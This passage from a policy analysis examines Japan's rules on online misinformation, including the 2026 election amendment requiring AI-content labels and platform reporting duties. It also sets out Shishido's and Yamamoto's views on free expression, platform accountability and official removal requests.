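Acting before a complaint raises the problem of "general monitoring", a duty to search everything users post. According to the ministry's commentary on the Act, platforms have no such duty. Google argued that the key question is whether the law requires a check or the company chooses to make it. LINE Yahoo said it already makes most of its removals without waiting for user reports.

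The group also heard about a ruling by the EU's highest court that a judge may order Facebook to remove posts identical to one already found unlawful. The court did not regard this as general monitoring. It also allowed orders against equivalent posts, as long as the platform need not make its own assessment. Such a rule could help against scammers who repost the same fake advert, but less against those who keep changing it.

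### The 2026 election amendment

The most substantial new law since the report covers only elections. It amends the Public Offices Election Act and the Information Distribution Platform Act. Parliament passed it on 13 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 March 2027. It came from a cross-party council of lawmakers on election campaigning, not from one of MIC's study groups.

One part of the law requires anyone who distributes campaign material online to state on the viewer's screen when an image or video was made or altered with AI, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' outline of the bill. The rule also covers material against a candidate, but only from the official start of the campaign to polling day. It exempts minor edits and anything viewers would not mistake for real footage. The 2024 group had left this kind of legal duty for later, and parliament has now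 created one for election material.

The other part applies to the large operators that the minister designates under the Information Distribution Platform Act. They must take measures to reduce the harm from false, distorted or unlawful information that could undermine a fair election, and each year they must publish what they did. *選挙の偽情報対策、大手SNSに推奨措置の指針案* (春夏冬, 2026) lists nine operators: the first five, plus Dwango, Pinterest, CyberAgent and Shonan Seibu Home. *SNS規制は効くのか。誰が効果を確かめるのか* (Furuta, 2026) gives the number as 13.

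MIC published a draft guideline on 23 October, with comments due by 24 November. It suggests measures in nine areas, several of which resemble ideas in the 2024 report:

- On income, operators could tighten the conditions for paying users, reconsider payments tied to views, or stop paying people who spread harmful election information.
- To promote reliable sources, they could give prominence to official notices and to the candidates' and parties' own information, rank false claims lower, and add warnings where fact-checkers think a post is probably false.
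- For AI images and video, they could make labelling easy for users, and detect and label harmful material themselves when the poster has not done so.
- Against bots, they could look for mass posting by software or large numbers of devices, then delete the posts or suspend the accounts.

The other areas are staffing, removal under the operator's own terms, information about who is posting, cooperation with election officials and others, and scientific analysis.

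Operators choose which of these measures to adopt. Ichiro Aisawa, one of the bill's sponsors, told parliament that this was meant to respect free expression as much as possible, and that operators would not face official sanctions or penalties for their choice. The draft does not require the removal of any particular post and warns against deletion where other means would do. It avoids giving examples of harmful posts in case operators treat them as a list of things to delete.

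An operator that fails in its duty to publish can receive a recommendation and then an order, and if it disobeys the order, the company faces a fine of up to ¥100 million. So an operator could adopt weak measures without penalty, provided that it reported them properly.

### Who can check whether it works

This resembles the risk assessments that the 2024 group proposed, but without the outside review. Operators evaluate themselves, and the draft asks them to be as critical and objective as they can and to give figures where possible.

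Furuta, who broadly approves of the draft, thinks this is its main weakness. A platform can count the accounts it stopped paying, but that count does not show whether voters saw less false information. Outsiders need data to find that out, and access has worsened. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used, in August 2024, and X now charges a lot for data. TikTok told the successor group that its research tool is not available in Japan.

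A study of the recent election for governor of Okinawa is an example of what outsiders can learn when they do get data. Six regional newspapers worked with Yuya Shibuya, who had also studied the Noto posts, and found 7,819 YouTube videos about the race, with about 183 million views in total. The two main candidates' official accounts received only about 1.5 per cent of those views. Of the 100 most-watched videos, 60 were negative about Denny Tamaki and none were negative about his main rival, Genta Koja. Nobody could have measured this imbalance without the data, but the figures do not show that the videos were false or changed any votes.

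Furuta also points out that a legal right to data may not be enough. EU law gives approved researchers access to platform data, yet in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Japan has no comparable right. Its new rules start in March 2027, shortly before nationwide local elections, and the public will depend largely on the operators' own reports to judge whether the rules worked.

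## Shishido's argument on free expression and platform accountability

The 2024 report and the draft election guideline mostly do not specify what platforms should delete. Shishido has his own reasons for this restraint, but he seldom gave them while chairing. At the Information Flow Study Group's last meeting, in September 2024, he said that as chair he had had little occasion to offer opinions, according to 総務省's minutes. He explained his reasons more fully on 18 May 2026 to the Consumer Commission (消費者委員会), a Cabinet Office panel that monitors consumer policy and was then reviewing how the Information Distribution Platform Act was working.

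In his written opinion for that meeting, Shishido described a dilemma. If the state obliges platforms to police what users say to each other, this can amount to censorship through an intermediary. If the state leaves platforms to regulate themselves, they become private censors, and competition problems follow. He did not spell out the competition problems, but one likely worry is that a user excluded from a dominant network has few other ways to reach the same audience.

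He had first put the point to the commission in April 2025, when 消費者委員会 (2025) held a hearing on "rescue services", such as the emergency plumbers people find online. He added that platforms have little expertise in protecting consumers in such cases and little incentive to do it, so they need to work with the government. If nothing is done, people who can't tell which information is useful may lose money, and he feared that they would eventually stop trusting anything they read online.

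### The constitutional background

Article 21 of Japan's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, the press and all other forms of expression, and bans censorship. In a 1984 customs case, the Supreme Court defined censorship narrowly, as an administrative body's general practice of examining material before publication and prohibiting what it finds unsuitable. A law that made platforms delete posts already online would probably fall outside that definition. Shishido uses the term more broadly, but he said only that such a law *can* be censorship through an intermediary. The danger is that officials could use a company to do what the constitution forbids them to do themselves.

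The courts also read Article 21 as protecting the audience's right to know, which the 2024 report listed among its principles. When members of the public worried about censorship, the group replied that acting against false information partly serves to secure the foundations of free expression. Shishido made the same argument in his closing remarks, according to the minutes of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. He mentioned a news video that somebody had re-edited to attack a group of foreigners, and said that society had to prevent such things while keeping the state from intervening too much. He hoped for a society in which information flows freely and people pick out what is correct under healthy competition.

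Platforms have a constitutional claim too. In January 2017 the Supreme Court rejected a man's request that Google remove search results about his arrest. It reasoned that the results are partly Google's own expression, because Google designs the software that produces them to follow its own policy. The results also help the public find information. The man could therefore have them removed only if his interest in privacy clearly outweighed the reasons for showing them.

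Shishido did not cite this decision in May 2026, but it helps explain why he warned against over-regulating platforms and the public's right to know. The decision does not protect every platform equally. In a 2022 case about old posts on Twitter, the Supreme Court dropped the requirement that the privacy interest *clearly* outweigh competing interests.

### Unlawful first, removal duties second

Shishido argued that before lawmakers impose any duty to remove posts or adverts, they should consider making the content itself unlawful and the sender's liability clear. According to the minutes published by 消費者委員会 (2026), he called this the proper route in a state under the rule of law. It makes sense to blame a platform for helping people send something only after Parliament has decided that they may not send it. Otherwise, a platform would have to delete something its author was legally free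 to say.

He likewise read the Act as leaving the definition of what is unlawful to other statutes, such as the Penal Code, the laws on particular industries and the law against misleading adverts.

A commission member who studies French law asked how far the state could act against legal adverts that push young people into buying things they don't need. Shishido replied that parliament may ban a category of expression if the ban passes the constitutional tests, but that deciding whether a particular post belongs to the category is more delicate, especially before anyone has seen the post. Officials can decide this under a set procedure if the rule depends on outward features, such as the use of certain words, and not on the ideas expressed. Otherwise the decision has to wait for a court. He thought many rules on consumer advertising were of the kind officials can apply.

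Shishido acknowledged that the courts can't judge every doubtful post on social media, so he favoured co-regulation, in which the law requires companies to set up systems for stopping unlawful material and leaves much of the detail to private bodies. His precedent was the filtering of children's mobile phones. The law described harmful material in general terms, and EMA, an independent private organisation, turned this description into criteria for which community sites the filters should let through.

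That example covered harmful as well as unlawful material, so Shishido does not rule out every legal framework for lawful content. However, a filter on a child's phone leaves the site available to everyone else, and he still wanted several layers of decision-making between the state and the content.

### Where the state should act

Shishido told 消費者委員会 that transparency and accountability rules work in some places and not in others. He wanted enforcement that was neither excessive nor too weak. Although he is cautious about regulating speech, he thought such enforcement would require the government to have considerable powers and staff, including for gathering and analysing information.

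He gave the state three roles. As a regulator it makes and enforces rules, and as a supporter it helps consumers and their organisations. He also called it an "anchor of trust", a term from computer security for the starting point that all other checks rely on. He described this third role rather vaguely, as making clear how the parties ought to behave and what they can take for granted.

He also complained that debates about online information tend to dwell on what to impose on platforms. He preferred to look at everyone involved, including the advertisers who supply the money and the YouTubers who live on a share of it, and then find where a rule would do the most good.

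Advertisers are one such point, and they often do not know what they are funding. Shishido argued that consumer policy could give businesses a reason to care, since a company that wants to treat its customers well should not be paying for material that harms them. If advertisers became choosier, intermediaries and video makers would have to adjust, and regulators could then target any remaining duties on platforms more precisely. The idea is attractive because nobody has to judge what users say. But it depends on advertisers being willing to pay for better placement, which Shishido hoped they would do but gave no evidence for.

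### Consumers who are vulnerable and also spread posts

Shishido described consumers as vulnerable online because their rationality is limited and because companies collect data about them and use algorithms to predict their behavior. The protections he listed in the opinion include filtering on the receiver's side and rules against dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they did not mean to make. He also wanted someone to assess whether digital advertising as a whole is excessive or unpleasant for viewers.

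The same people can harm others by spreading false claims. The ministry told the meeting about a May 2025 survey in which about half of respondents thought the false claims they were shown were true or probably true. A quarter of those who had come across such claims had spread them.

Shishido spoke of consumers' "responsibility", though he admitted that the word was a little harsh. He wanted companies and public bodies to help users avoid doing something they could fairly be blamed for, through general advice, a warning just before somebody reposts, and limits on whatever tempts people to spread false claims. He was not proposing to prosecute people for careless reposting. For schools, he suggested using the high-school civics course called Public (公共), where pupils could consider one post from legal, economic and political points of view.

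His comments on AI were brief. In the opinion, he asked the commission to act early on generative AI and on AI agents, software that carries out tasks for its user. He wanted it to study how they might harm or serve consumers' interests, and to coordinate this with the work on information flows. In discussion, he said that high-school pupils already use AI heavily, with unexpected results, and urged the commission to press the education ministry to teach its proper use while the curriculum was under revision. He also thought consumer groups could use generative AI to get their message across.

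None of this is a rule for AI companies, and Shishido did not say how his dilemma would apply to an agent that chooses what its user reads or buys. Such an agent could make people easier to predict, or it could do the filtering he wanted for them.

### A false post after an earthquake

Suppose somebody posts an hour after an earthquake that a bridge has collapsed, when it is still standing. The post doesn't name anyone, sell anything or break any law. Dozens of accounts then copy it word for word to earn advertising income, as some may have done after the Noto earthquake. Shishido did not discuss this kind of case before the commission, but fairly definite answers follow from his principles.

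The government should not order the platform to delete the post, because no law prohibits the post. Parliament could consider banning posts of this kind, but reading a post does not show whether it is false. Someone has to inspect the bridge, and for the first few hours officials may not know its condition either. On Shishido's reasoning, this counts against letting officials alone decide which posts must be removed.

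The Act's fast procedure doesn't apply either, because the post violates nobody's rights. But the government can immediately act as the anchor of trust by publishing road conditions in a form that platforms and newsrooms can rely on.

The platform has more freedom and may delete the post under its own rules. The Act's transparency duties then give the public some protection against arbitrary private censorship. Milder steps fit Shishido's argument better. The platform can show official road information first, ask users whether they are sure before they repost, and stop paying for copies of the post. Shishido's own examples were warnings, and stopping payment is an inference from his call to limit the motives for spreading falsehoods. Several platforms already put reliable information first in disasters, a voluntary practice that the ministry encourages through a public-awareness programme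 called Digital Positive Action.

Under this approach, a worried user who reposts the claim would not be legally liable, though she ought to check the road authority's page first. The people copying it for money are more to blame, but they would not be liable either unless parliament changed the law. Advertisers could try to avoid funding such accounts.

### How well the argument holds up

Many people would see the claim about the bridge before any of these steps took effect, and a driver or an ambulance might take a long detour because of it. The obvious objection, that Shishido leaves lawful falsehoods largely untouched, is correct as far as compulsory deletion goes.

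The best reply is that platforms have tools other than deletion. Most of the harm comes from the spread of the post, which a platform can slow without silencing the author. Shishido's argument also allows a ban on a kind of falsehood that proves dangerous enough, as long as parliament passes the ban openly and it survives constitutional review. This reply works better against people who copy posts for money than against sincere believers, and it offers little against a single false claim that does its damage in the first hour. His approach accepts some of that damage to avoid having officials rule on what is true during an emergency. His condition could also backfire if a parliament shocked by a disaster made far too much speech unlawful.

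Zennyo, a Kobe University economist on the commission, worried that the Act might even reassure platforms that they need only wait for complaints. Shishido answered that publishing what each company removes shows who is making an effort, and he hoped that social norms and users' opinions would then give the others at least a weak incentive. Anything stronger might mean asking companies to monitor every post, and lawmakers would have to weigh the drawbacks of that.

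Zennyo was not fully convinced. He thought companies would take precautions only if they expected financial penalties, such as fines, for failing to, and he mentioned American lawsuits over algorithms that allegedly made users addicted. This is a good point, and Shishido's argument does not fully answer it. The concern about censorship is strong when a fine depends on which posts a company leaves up, but much weaker when it depends on how the company designed its service. Shishido did leave room for such rules. When the commission's deputy chair asked whether a new law was needed, he said the state could regulate the platform if an analysis of the whole chain showed that the platform was at fault.

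Transparency also works only if somebody reads the reports. The first annual reports under the Act were due at the end of May 2026. The ministry told 消費者委員会 that it would mainly check compliance with the rules on handling requests and had no plans to set performance targets. Shishido therefore welcomed the idea of consumer groups analysing the reports. If that did not work well, he said, platforms could disclose the information to a council where consumer representatives would examine it and give advice. The 2024 group had discussed such a council, and Shishido said he supported the idea.

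The hardest problem for Shishido is the informal request, in which an official who can't order a deletion telephones the company and asks for one. Members of the Information Flow Study Group had raised this at its first meeting in November 2023. According to the minutes published by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Naoto Ikegai, who studies European and Japanese digital law, asked whether governments should make informal requests in an emergency or have parliament create a proper framework. Eijiro Mizutani wanted the government's dealings with platforms to be more open. Some people who commented on the group's draft report, which drew 1,706 submissions, later warned that requests from agencies could work much like censorship.

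Shishido's condition about unlawful content does not solve this, because it applies to duties and a request imposes no duty. He wanted to improve the requests by giving agencies a clear legal basis and procedure, and by letting the public check how agencies use them. In his experience, foreign platforms always ask whether a request comes from a reliable agency that has made a reliable judgement. By statute, the health minister and prefectural governors can already ask for the removal of adverts for unapproved medicines.

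Platforms also have to publish how many requests they receive from public bodies and how many they act on. These totals are useful, but they would not reveal that a ministry had pressured a company over a lawful post that embarrassed the ministry. A rule limiting official requests to unlawful content would follow naturally from Shishido's argument, but he did not propose one to the commission.

### Yamamoto and "informational health"

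Tatsuhiko Yamamoto (山本龍彦), a constitutional scholar at Keio University, was Shishido's deputy on both the Information Flow Study Group and its successor, and sits on the Consumer Commission. He is known for the idea of "informational health" (情報的健康), which he developed with the computational social scientist Fujio Toriumi. They compare information to food and argue that people should take in a balanced variety to build some resistance to falsehoods.

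Yamamoto's argument starts with the platforms' business model. At the successor group's first meeting, he said that the attention economy and AI had transformed the information space by rewarding provocative content, according to minutes from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. He told the commission in 2026 that people pay for free videos with their time and attention, and that primary schools should teach this just as they teach children to pay for sweets. By this reasoning, taking someone's time without their agreement is similar to taking their money.

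He also wanted consumer groups to rate platforms' published reports, much like restaurant reviews, so that users would take notice and platforms would have a commercial reason to improve. He preferred private reviewers because they would be less like censors than the state would be, and he thought it healthier to have several.

Shishido called this use of the reports a very good thing, and Yamamoto said he entirely agreed with him about official requests. Yamamoto added that if the published figures showed which agency had asked for what kind of removal, the public could use them to monitor the agencies as well as the platforms. This would help expose ministries that pressure companies, provided that platforms also recorded informal approaches.

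The two men did not openly disagree in these meetings, and they differ mainly in emphasis. Yamamoto talks more about attention and market pressure, and Shishido more about who has the legal authority to decide. But their concerns overlap. Shishido also wants to limit the motives for spreading falsehoods, and at the 2024 meeting he named the handling of personal data as a cause of the attention economy's harms. Yamamoto suggested that better service design could correct the law's heavy reliance on action after a complaint, for example through prompts to reword a comment, notes that add context to a post, and identity checks. He agreed that having the government stop particular posts in advance would come very close to censorship.
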